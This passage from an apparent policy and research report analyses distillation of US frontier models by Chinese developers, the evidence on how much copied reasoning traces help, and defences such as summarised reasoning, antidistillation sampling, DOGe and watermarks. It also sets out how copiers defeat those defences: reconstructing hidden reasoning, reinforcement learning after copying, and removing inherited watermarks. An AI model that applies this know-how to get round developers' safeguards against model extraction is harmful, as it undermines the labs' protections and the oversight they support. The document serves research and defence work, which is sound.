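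Uren sees more promise in penalties against particular companies. Anthropic had suggested this in its letter about Alibaba, noting that Alibaba is listed in New York and operates in the US. But Uren doubts that the US government would impose such penalties. Reuters reported in mid-June that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing. Uren concludes that the US lacks the leverage to change how Chinese developers behave.

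The House Select Committee on the CCP, which examined how Chinese organisations acquire US chips and models, takes nearly the opposite view of American leverage. It argues that China depends on foreign computing power because it can't make enough advanced chips, and that gaps in US policy and enforcement have kept Washington from exploiting that dependence. The argument is strongest for chips, because the government can threaten to cut off a data-centre company in Malaysia from its Nvidia supply but has no comparable leverage over an anonymous reseller.

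Just Security argues that even if the market survives, the government has its own interest in keeping copied capabilities out of China's military and intelligence systems, whatever the labs lose in sales. On this view, sanctions could be worthwhile if they delayed or weakened the models that reach those systems. This responds to the suggestion that the US shouldn't bother, but it doesn't address Uren's doubt that the US will act.

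Uren also wrote before the labs introduced their main technical changes, which expose a gap in his argument. He focuses on who can get access, but hidden reasoning, preserved thinking and altered answers make each exchange less useful to a copier, whoever sent the request. A transfer station can pass on only what the model returns, so it can't sell a reasoning trace that the lab withholds. Resellers could therefore keep serving millions of students while becoming a worse source of training data. However, they could still sell ordinary answers, and some copiers have got past earlier protections for reasoning.

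### Whether the crackdown is slowing Chinese developers

Distillation still seemed to be working as late as October. Two models released that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). This fits OpenAI's tests, in which attempts to extract GPT-6 Astra's reasoning succeeded about half the time. OpenAI later strengthened the protections in GPT-6.2 Astra.

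On November 26, Reuters cited a person familiar with Moonshot who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. The person said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to copy (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Zhipu had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times reports that one person blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards.

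The reported delay is some of the best evidence that the safeguards work, because it comes from the copiers' side. Anthropic estimates that its new methods cut the data distillers get by 90 to 99%, but that figure covers only what left its own servers. A delayed model suggests that the developer couldn't easily replace what it had lost. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from a few anonymous people, and staff at a company that is running late may prefer to blame American measures rather than their own mistakes.

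The effects of the safeguards are also hard to separate from those of the chip limits that tightened in the same month. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three American inputs that Chinese developers have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the answers of US models. Washington and the labs acted to restrict all three in November. The table shows which cause the reports give for each delay and whether the delay had already happened.

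| Reported effect | Cause given | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's work slows | Distillation safeguards | Already happening, according to one person |
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Partly distillation safeguards | Happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of 2026 into 2027 | New rule on overseas computing | Possible |
| Moonshot's gap between major models grows from 6 months to 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Possible |
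| Tencent's next model comes late | Chip restrictions, according to an analyst | Announced by Tencent |

The longest delays are forecasts that depend on access to chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double only if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad, which would push Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027. The safeguards are connected to the shorter delays that had already occurred. One model due in November was behind schedule, but the new computing rule can hardly explain that, because it took effect only on November 19. Older chip controls may have contributed.

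The rule is strict enough to make those forecasts believable. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a data centre outside the US needs a licence to receive US chips if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on a close relative of the H100. It would have taken about 155 days on 750 chips, and the newest Chinese models are several times larger. KIberblick, citing The Information, also reports that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

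Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributes the slowdown in Chinese AI to the chip restrictions (EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026)). Tencent's delay fits her explanation, especially as the US agencies didn't accuse Tencent of distillation. For Moonshot and Zhipu, the two causes probably make each other worse, because a developer that can't copy a skill has to teach it to the model by trial and error, which takes more computing power, and a shortage of chips gives a developer more reason to copy.

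A rough comparison of Moonshot and Zhipu may eventually help show whether the safeguards are slowing them down. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models and is looking for more in Europe, while Zhipu has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips, as Constantin reports. The overseas computing rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more. If Zhipu falls behind as much as Moonshot does, the safeguards are more likely to be a cause, although Chinese chips could also be holding Zhipu back.

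Moonshot found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too hard to copy, but it switched to distilling other models, which limits what the two labs have achieved. Zhipu had earlier done something similar, giving up on Fable and using models with weaker protections. Google relies on its protections against distillation when it sells to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, yet Moonshot apparently thought Google's models were worth trying. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Moonshot reached Gemini through a Singapore subsidiary, and Google did not immediately respond to Reuters.

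## Experiments on what a copier gains

Moonshot's and Zhipu's reported troubles suggest that the labs' safeguards have reduced the supply of copied data. How much this hurts a copier depends on how much data it needs. Improving a single skill takes little data. In published experiments, a few thousand good examples roughly doubled a mid-sized model's score at fixing software. Improving many skills takes far more, which helps explain why the campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges.

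### Early copies of ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that early copies of ChatGPT learned its style but not its factual accuracy. The researchers trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the copies did no better than the same models had before this training, and more data didn't help.

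Copying a narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in a test of factual knowledge, and a student model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Training on 100,000 answers to all kinds of requests had not improved accuracy on the test.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also found that starting with a larger student model helped more than adding copied data. Chinese developers now start with far stronger models than LLaMA, so the disappointing 2023 results are weak evidence of what they can gain today.

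### What changed with reasoning traces

Reasoning traces made small data sets much more useful. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and used a Google Gemini model's reasoning and answers to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model. The student model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on the whole pool was not substantially better. The student model had probably already learned most of the mathematics, and training on the traces got it to work through problems at length.

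DeepSeek used much more data in January 2025, when it trained several small models on about 800,000 examples made with its reasoning model R1. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compares one of these models, with 7 billion parameters, to a baseline model without such training. The DeepSeek model scored 51% on AIME 2024, compared with 15% for the baseline, and averaged 42.9% across 12 tests of mathematics, coding and science, compared with 24.0%. DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics rather than from the baseline, so these differences don't measure exactly what the training added.

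Guha and colleagues also built a series of open data sets, each larger than the last, and used them to train 7-billion-parameter students.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 31.8% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 44.1% |
| 1 million | 60.7% | 47.0% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.7% |

Size accounts for only part of this improvement, because the researchers also got better at choosing questions and changed teachers for the last data set. Their new teacher, QwQ-32B, scored lower than R1 on the tests but produced better students. They also found they could make a data set at least 16 times larger by asking the teacher each question repeatedly, so a copier who runs out of good questions can still collect useful answers.

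### Coding agents

For coding agents, each training example is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including its reasoning, its actions and their results. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,319 trajectories collected from Claude Sonnet 4. The trained model solved 48.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 24% to 29% before training, depending on the test set-up.

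Such data is cheap. Shen and colleagues put the cost of a similar trajectory from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about $0.52, so 5,319 of them would cost around $2,800.

The table combines several of their results for Qwen3-32B, with open GLM models as teachers. The last column estimates how many exchanges the trajectories contain, assuming 20 to 60 per trajectory, the range where most solved tasks fell in *SWE-Master* (2026).

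| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | Exchanges they contain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | None |
| 3,000 | 40.6% | 60,000 to 180,000 |
| 4,200 | 41.0% | 84,000 to 252,000 |
| 16,000 | 47.1% | 320,000 to 960,000 |
| 25,000 | 49.5% | 500,000 to 1.5 million |

The first 3,000 trajectories added 16 percentage points, and the next 22,000 added only 9. A safeguard that limited a copier to 3,000 trajectories instead of 25,000 would remove 88% of the data but only about a third of the gain. The two larger data sets came from a newer GLM model, but Shen and colleagues found that the choice between the two teachers made little difference until the data sets became large.

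*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 100,000 trajectories and tested a wider range of skills. Its Qwen3-32B student improved from 22.8% to 44.8% on average across seven tests of agents. Copying helped with some skills far more than others, even with a large and varied data set. The student's score rose from 9% to 44% on the finance test, but by less than four points on a test of code editing in several programming languages.

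When Raoof and colleagues increased the training data from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, the student hardly improved. It kept improving when they instead had a model rewrite 997 of the original questions into more than 21,000 variants.

A student can match its teacher in a narrow area. Shen and colleagues trained a student on 8,000 trajectories about Django, a widely used web framework. It solved 52.2% of the Django problems, while its teacher solved 51.2%, a difference within the margin of error. They expect that students generally won't perform much better than their teachers.

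### Reasoning traces compared with answers alone

Much of the benefit disappears without the reasoning. Shen and colleagues removed it from 4,200 trajectories, leaving only the agent's actions. The student's score fell from 41% to 23%, about what it had scored before any training. They ran the version without reasoning only once, but the drop is far larger than the usual variation between their runs.

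In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They trained a small Llama model on the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash show to customers. Its score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher model. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4%. The starting score may have been so low partly because the model didn't answer in the form the test required, so its mathematical ability may have improved less than the scores suggest.

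A model can learn from a teacher's answers without seeing its reasoning. In *Caliber* (2026), three small students improved by 3 to 7 percentage points after training on a teacher's answers to 12,042 multiple-choice questions, which included a score for each option but no reasoning. The scores contain more information than the plain text most API customers get, so plain answers would probably have helped less.

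### Teachers as graders

The evidence that a teacher's grades are valuable is weaker. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), one of the few papers to isolate the effect of grading on coding agents, trained a small model by reinforcement learning. The model was rewarded either for passing software tests or according to a grader that judged its steps against a rubric. It solved 38.9% of problems when trained with the grader and 36.2% when trained with the tests alone. The experiment doesn't show how much a frontier model such as Claude would add as the grader.

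Alibaba reported that a student model scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 when a teacher model guided the student's own attempts, compared with 55.0% after the student copied the teacher's answers. But Alibaba owned both models, so the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities for every token, while an API customer might get a single grade for a whole answer.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest US models as graders throughout reinforcement learning. He considers such grades messy and too expensive. He thinks DeepSeek's grading requests to Claude were more likely a small experiment or a way to start its own grading model.

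Developers can also do reinforcement learning without a teacher if software can check the answers. Raoof and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter student on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified:

- Before any training, the student solved 5.3%.
- With reinforcement learning alone, it solved 1.0%.
- With copied trajectories alone, it solved 23.7%.
- With copied trajectories followed by reinforcement learning, it solved 35.7%.

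The student needed some copied data before it could learn from its own attempts, but reinforcement learning then replaced much of the copying. A student trained on 10,000 trajectories and then on 5,000 practice tasks averaged 27.9% across the seven tests. One trained on 100,000 trajectories averaged about the same (27.4%), although it did better on SWE-bench Verified. A developer that is good at reinforcement learning might therefore need only a tenth as much copied data. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes the Chinese labs' reinforcement learning systems as excellent.

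### Why the campaigns were so much larger

In its September report, Anthropic said its own research had found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic tasks, coding, data analysis and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. But the report doesn't name the student models or give any scores or the number of exchanges used. The campaigns ranged from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, so it is unclear how many "fewer" means.

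The published experiments make the claim plausible, but if a few thousand examples are enough, it is unclear why Alibaba would collect 151 million exchanges. Part of the gap arises because the experiments are measured in trajectories, each of which can contain many of the exchanges that Anthropic counts. *SWE-Next* (2026) used 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, each with up to 40 steps. That is at most 148,000 exchanges, close to the size of DeepSeek's campaign in Anthropic's February report. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges all came from coding agents, they would make up about 217,000 to 650,000 trajectories at 20 to 60 exchanges each, only a few times more than Raoof and colleagues used.

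The number of skills a company wants to copy explains more of the difference. A company that wanted 100,000 trajectories for each of ten skills would need 20 to 60 million exchanges, a range that includes Moonshot's 23 million. Lambert says developers' data sets for this kind of training contain around a million prompts.

This also explains why Lambert, writing in Interconnects, dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as barely enough for a substantial experiment, even though data sets of that size have produced large gains. That many exchanges would make little difference to a big developer training a general model, but they could be enough to teach one new skill. Lambert thinks copying helps most when a developer enters a field where US models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

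Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens. Coding agents resend earlier steps with each request, so a large share of the tokens in the exchanges could be repeated text.

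Copiers also discard some of the data they collect. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports gains of up to 10.8 percentage points on SWE-bench from 1,800 carefully selected trajectories. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), 704 complex trajectories gave results comparable to much larger sets on most tests. A copier with a small final data set may therefore have collected much more data than it used.

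Checking whether answers are correct seems to matter less than choosing instructive ones. Shen and colleagues trained equally good student models on verified and unverified trajectories, at least with up to 7,400 examples. Raoof and colleagues got better results by dropping trajectories with fewer than five turns. A copier can do this kind of filtering on its own computers, without sending the lab any requests.

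Other exchanges never become training examples, such as the ones Zhipu used to clean text it already had. Grading can also use up many exchanges. If a student made eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks and Claude graded each attempt once, the grading would take 800,000 exchanges without adding any text for the student to imitate.

The experiments also start with weak students, and it is easier to raise a model from 24% to 49% than to improve one that already performs nearly as well as its teacher. Developers such as Alibaba need examples of the hard tasks their models still fail, and these are scarcer. None of these experiments measured how much a near-frontier model gains from a frontier teacher, which matters most for judging the campaigns. Anthropic may have relevant data, since it can train students on Claude without anyone's permission.

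### How much ordinary business traffic would be enough

A Chinese-owned company that openly uses a US model in Singapore could collect a useful data set without sending any extra requests, so its usage would look to the lab like ordinary software work. If it employed 200 software engineers and each gave a coding agent five tasks a day, it would accumulate 1,000 trajectories every working day. After six working days it would have more than the 5,319 that Shen and colleagues got from Claude, and after about five months it would have 100,000.

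Such a company would also have good prompts, which its engineers write every day as part of their jobs and which copiers otherwise struggle to get. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of requests a copier can send from the number of different prompts it has, and point out that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale. Lambert also considers prompts the hardest part. Xiaomi evidently valued prompts from real work, since it sent Claude its own users' coding sessions to create training data.

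Consumer apps produce even more traffic. According to Anthropic, a China-based studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That studio used resellers, but a legitimate app with the same traffic would reach a million exchanges in six days.

However, most of those exchanges would not be very useful for training a general model. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, using 10,000 trajectories from each. Student models trained on the best source for software repair solved 32% of the SWE-bench problems in their test, while those trained on the worst-ranked source solved none. Straits Parcel's chatbot records could probably train a good delivery chatbot, but they would do little to help its parent company build a rival to GPT.

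The engineers' records would be more useful, but they would lack the model's full reasoning. That could make them much less valuable, given that Shen and colleagues' student model lost 18 points without it. Raoof and colleagues tried five models as teachers and found that the strongest, GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the worst students. They don't establish why. It may be partly because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning, although Guha and colleagues had already found that a stronger model isn't always a better teacher.

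Usage limits can't solve the problem for a customer like this, because to keep the company below 5,000 trajectories a year, the lab would have to limit it to 20 coding tasks per working day, or one per engineer every two weeks.

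## Experiments on hidden, altered and marked answers

Volume limits can't stop a company whose ordinary work already produces enough training data, so a lab has to make each answer less useful for copying its model. It can hide the model's reasoning, or alter the reasoning so that a student model learns badly from it. Both defences did well in tests that ended when the student finished copying. When researchers trained students further by reinforcement learning, most of the damage disappeared. A watermark can help the lab prove afterwards that a student trained on its text, but it doesn't stop the student from learning.

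### Training on summaries instead of full reasoning

Experiments suggest that training a student on summaries of its teacher's reasoning can work worse than giving it no reasoning, even though the summaries contain some of that reasoning. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained students to carry out tasks on websites, using a teacher that wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning at a time.

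| What the student trained on | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Actions with full reasoning | 41.5% |
| Actions only | 33.6% |
| Actions with reasoning cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Actions with reasoning cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |
| Actions with more summarised reasoning | 24.4% |

The paper's explanation for the cut-off reasoning is that the student learned to stop mid-thought. The last row comes from a teacher that was allowed more thinking. The researchers suspect that this teacher did more of its thinking internally and wrote out only a condensed version.

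Summaries from a commercial model did even more harm in a mathematics experiment. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. The student scored 16.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Meta had reported about 52% for the original Llama model on the larger test that MATH500 comes from. Another student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on a teacher's answers alone. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen's developers had already optimised it for this kind of problem, so its score had further to fall.

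These scores make the protection look stronger than it is. A developer that tests its models would notice the damage and discard the summaries. It would lose some money and time, but its model would be no worse than before.

A copier may also be able to reconstruct approximate reasoning from what the lab does show. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Llama student on reconstructed reasoning, it scored 52.4%, about what Meta reported for the model before any of this training. The reconstruction therefore avoided the damage but did not clearly add skill. Their Qwen student's results are better evidence that a student learned something from the teacher. It scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics, compared with 19.7% when it learned from a weak open model's own reasoning.

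Anthropic says a real distiller, Moonshot, tried something similar when it attempted to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. The AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026) writes in *Updates, August 2026* that outsiders can only speculate about which techniques distillers use. He points out that distillers are unlikely to share their methods and that their accusers are likely to exaggerate the danger.

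### Anthropic's tests on its own transcripts

Anthropic described a more realistic test in a risk report in August 2026. It trained student models on transcripts from its own service and measured how much they improved with and without two defences. The first was summarising Claude's thinking. The second was shortening connector text, the remarks a model makes between uses of its tools, such as why it will open a particular file next. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a small Claude model rewrites each such passage of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase.

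The defences clearly reduced the students' gains in agentic coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. At that time, the rewriting of connector text apparently applied only to Claude Fable 5.

Rewriting connector text is particularly relevant to a company that collects its own engineers' sessions with a coding agent, because those sessions contain a lot of it. However, the company would still have the code and commands the agent produced. The rewriting also affects honest customers. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that people who want to follow what the model is doing get an impoverished version of its remarks, although he accepts this tradeoff to prevent distillation.

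Anthropic's definition of a successful attack requires about 10,000 transcripts or more, as well as a real improvement in coding, cyber-offence or biology. The 5,319 Claude trajectories that nearly doubled a student model's coding score in an earlier experiment would be too few to qualify. A lab that used this definition to set its alarms could therefore miss a small project that copied one skill.

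### How antidistillation sampling works

A lab can try to alter its model's text so that training on it makes a copying model worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this by shifting the teacher model's choice of words towards those likely to harm the student model.

The lab doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Write θ for the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) for its loss on a skill the lab wants to protect, such as mathematics. A higher loss means worse performance. The method then works as follows:

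1. The lab computes the gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ) once. This is the direction in which a change to the proxy's parameters raises the loss fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its parameters a tiny distance ε in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at mathematics.
3. Each time the teacher has to choose a token, the lab computes both copies' probabilities for every candidate token k, given the text so far, x. It compares them to get a harm score:

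$$\hat{\Delta}(k \mid x) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon g}(k \mid x) - \log p_{\theta}(k \mid x)}{\epsilon}$$

4. It adds the score to the teacher's own preference for the token and picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(k \mid x)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(k \mid x)\right)$$

T is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

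A token gets a positive harm score if the damaged copy of the proxy gives it a higher probability than the healthy copy does. Savani and colleagues show that, for small steps, this comparison measures how much the proxy's loss would rise if it trained on the token. Measuring the rise directly would mean training the proxy on each token in the vocabulary and retesting it each time. The comparison requires only two runs of a small model for each token the teacher writes.

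For example, suppose T is 1 and the teacher gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%. If λΔ̂ is 0 for the first word and 1 for the second, the second word's probability rises to about 40%. Both words were plausible, so a reader wouldn't notice the change. The same adjustment would raise the probability of a nonsense word from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. But if λΔ̂ were 7 for that word, the teacher would write it more than half the time. The strength setting therefore determines whether the text stays readable.

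### What it costs the teacher

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The proxy came from a different family, Qwen, so the method didn't depend on guessing the student correctly. At one setting, the teacher still answered about 70% of questions correctly, while training on its text left the student less accurate than before. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's text more random, did the same damage to the student but cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

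An accuracy of 70% is still a large sacrifice, since the teacher scored 82% at a milder setting. The paper's sample texts show what happens to the writing:

- At 82% accuracy, the reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet is easy to follow, apart from a stray phrase that calls her "Stingy Betty".
- At 71%, the reasoning about a painter's sales consists of the word "fiber" over and over, followed by an apology that the model only handles a certain kind of software request. The solution after it is correct.
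- At 28%, most of the text is nonsense in more than one language.

The accuracy score doesn't capture this problem because it depends only on the final answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also test whether the altered reasoning is fluent and usable.

A copier who read a few samples like the last two would know something was wrong. US agencies say Chinese developers already check the quality of the data they collect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore tries to make its changes hard to detect, altering only a few influential parts of the reasoning so that the rest stays coherent.

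### DOGe and other rewriting methods

Defensive Output Generation (DOGe) builds the alteration into the teacher itself. In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained only the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into probabilities for the next token. The training rewarded the teacher for correct answers and for giving probabilities that differed from a proxy student's. The second reward applied only to the reasoning, so that customers would still get correct final answers.

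The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for a DeepSeek teacher with 7 billion parameters and two students with about 1 billion each. The last two tests cover science questions and common sense.

| Test | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

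The defensive training used only GSM8K problems, yet it also lowered the students' scores on the other tests. But Li and colleagues are inconsistent about the baseline. In one place, it is the students before any copying, which would mean that copying made them worse. In another, it is students that copied the normal teacher, in which case some students may still have gained from the altered text.

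The strength of the defence is hard to set. A third of the default strength gave only modest protection, while a little over three times the default made both teacher and student almost useless. Even at a workable setting, the teacher occasionally wrote meaningless reasoning in mixed languages before giving the right answer.

DOGe has a practical advantage for a lab that suspects only some of its customers. The last layer is small, so the lab could easily switch between a normal version and a defensive one, and serve the defensive one only to accounts it had flagged. Any accounts flagged by mistake would get the defensive version too.

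Other researchers have tried to keep the reasoning useful to people. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes the model's asides, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts each conclusion before the steps that led to it. People can follow an argument in that order, but a model struggles to state a conclusion before working it out. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.88% on AIME 2024 after training on the reworded reasoning, compared with 54.17% after training on the original. In a survey of 31 people, most found the reworded text about as informative as the original and clearly preferred it to a summary.

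A seven-point loss would hardly deter a copier, but heavier rewriting lowers scores further. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), one version cut a student model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, to about 10%, which is close to random guessing. A version that replaced only 30 tokens in each trace had little effect.

These methods are of limited use to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they alter reasoning that the three labs already hide. Both DOGe and the method from Ding and colleagues deliberately leave the final answer unchanged. The labs could alter their summaries and connector text instead, but they couldn't safely alter the answers that customers pay for. If OpenAI made the code its models write harder to learn from, that code might also work less well.

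### Students that keep training

All of these experiments tested the student right after it finished copying, but a serious developer would then train it further with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of the tests with this extra stage. Students that copied first and then went through reinforcement learning did better than students that did only one of the two.

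They first retested antidistillation sampling with a student of only 0.5 billion parameters, at three strengths:

| Strength | Loss in teacher's accuracy (relative) | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as with normal text |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as with normal text |
| High | 86% | Still clearly worse |

At the low and mild strengths, the students also ended up better than one that had practised without copying anything, so the altered text had helped them, even though they looked damaged before they practised. The high strength worked only because the teacher had become very bad. Javaheri and colleagues consider the drawbacks of even the low strength too great for a lab to use it.

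Their explanation is that copying widens the range of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, even if the student still makes many mistakes. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful approaches more likely. A student that has learned from imperfect reasoning can therefore score badly at first and still have learned what it needs for this later training.

Hiding a model's reasoning lost much of its effect for the same reason. Javaheri and colleagues reconstructed approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model give to customers, then trained student models on it. After reinforcement learning, the students that learned from Claude and GPT did about as well as students trained on those models' full reasoning. The researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already fixed the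 flaw that would have exposed its full reasoning. They told all three labs about their results before publishing.

This is the strongest published evidence against relying on summaries, and it also casts doubt on Anthropic's tests. Javaheri and colleagues include those tests among the evaluations that stopped after copying, so Anthropic's student models might have recovered some of their lost gains with more training.

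However, the retests covered only mathematics, where software can easily check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. Good legal advice or a well-designed program is harder to reward automatically. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the computing power to train larger ones with reinforcement learning. Nobody has published the same comparison for a student close to the frontier.

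### How a word-list watermark works

A watermark is a detectable pattern in a model's answers that isn't intended to weaken a student trained on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a kind in which the lab uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into listed and unlisted words, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose listed words. The division usually changes from one position to the next, so a reader can't spot a favoured word. Someone with the key can count how many listed words a text contains.

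Suppose that a text has 1,000 words and that 25% of the words in unmarked text would be on the list. The lab expects 250 listed words but finds 310. With n for the number of words, γ for the expected share and G for the number found, the score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}} = \frac{310 - 250}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 4.4$$

The excess is about 4.4 standard deviations. An unmarked text would score this high about once in 170,000 tries if each word is an independent test. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a careful test counts each one only once.

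*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a mark in text can pass to a model trained on it, an effect the paper calls radioactivity. A student trained on marked text uses the listed words slightly more often than expected, so the lab can identify it with high confidence.

The mark is weaker in the student's text than in the teacher's, so the lab needs more text to detect it. If listed words made up 26% of the student's text instead of 31%, the lab would need about 36,000 words to reach the same score. The test is easier when the developer publishes the student's weights, as many Chinese developers do, because the lab can then read the model's probabilities. If a Chinese-owned company in Singapore used a student only inside its offices, the lab would have nothing to test.

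Marking answers does not prevent copying. *TextSeal* (2026) compared three watermarks, including Google's SynthID, with unmarked text. Student models trained on the text gained 10 to 15 points on GSM8K from a baseline of 64.5%, with no significant difference between marked and unmarked text.

### Whether the mark survives

A copier who expects a watermark can remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to remove the watermarks that a student model inherits from its teacher, and two of them removed the marks completely. One of those two needed little computing power and preserved what the student had learned. One of the paper's authors worked at Zhipu, one of the accused developers, so people there presumably know about these methods.

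A watermark is therefore most likely to catch a developer that doesn't expect one or doesn't bother to remove it. It might work well against a company that collects answers through its own account for a small project, and much less well against Alibaba or Moonshot. Finding no mark is only weak evidence that the developer didn't copy.

### How often the tests accuse an innocent model

A lab that accuses a rival in public needs a very low rate of false alarms. *Watermark Basins* (2026) measured that rate for a test that needs only a suspect model's text. If a lab accuses every model for which the test gives a probability of 5% or less, it should wrongly accuse 5% of innocent models. The researchers tried 100 keys on 65 combinations of an innocent model and a temperature setting, and the actual false alarm rates matched the intended ones.

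An error rate of 5% would be much too high in practice, since a lab that tested 200 innocent models would accuse about ten of them. The lab would need a far stricter threshold, perhaps one in 100,000. 65 combinations are too few to check that directly, so the lab would have to trust the mathematics behind the test.

Small trials can be even less informative. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) reports that a different watermark test produced no false alarms on ten innocent models, but calculates that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 25.89%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, the researchers would have needed about 300 innocent models and no false alarms.

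In a trial of 100 keys on each model, the test flagged a few models that hadn't copied, and all the false alarms came from the same two keys. The error rate was acceptable on average but not for every key. A lab should therefore check its own key on models that can't have copied it before accusing anyone.

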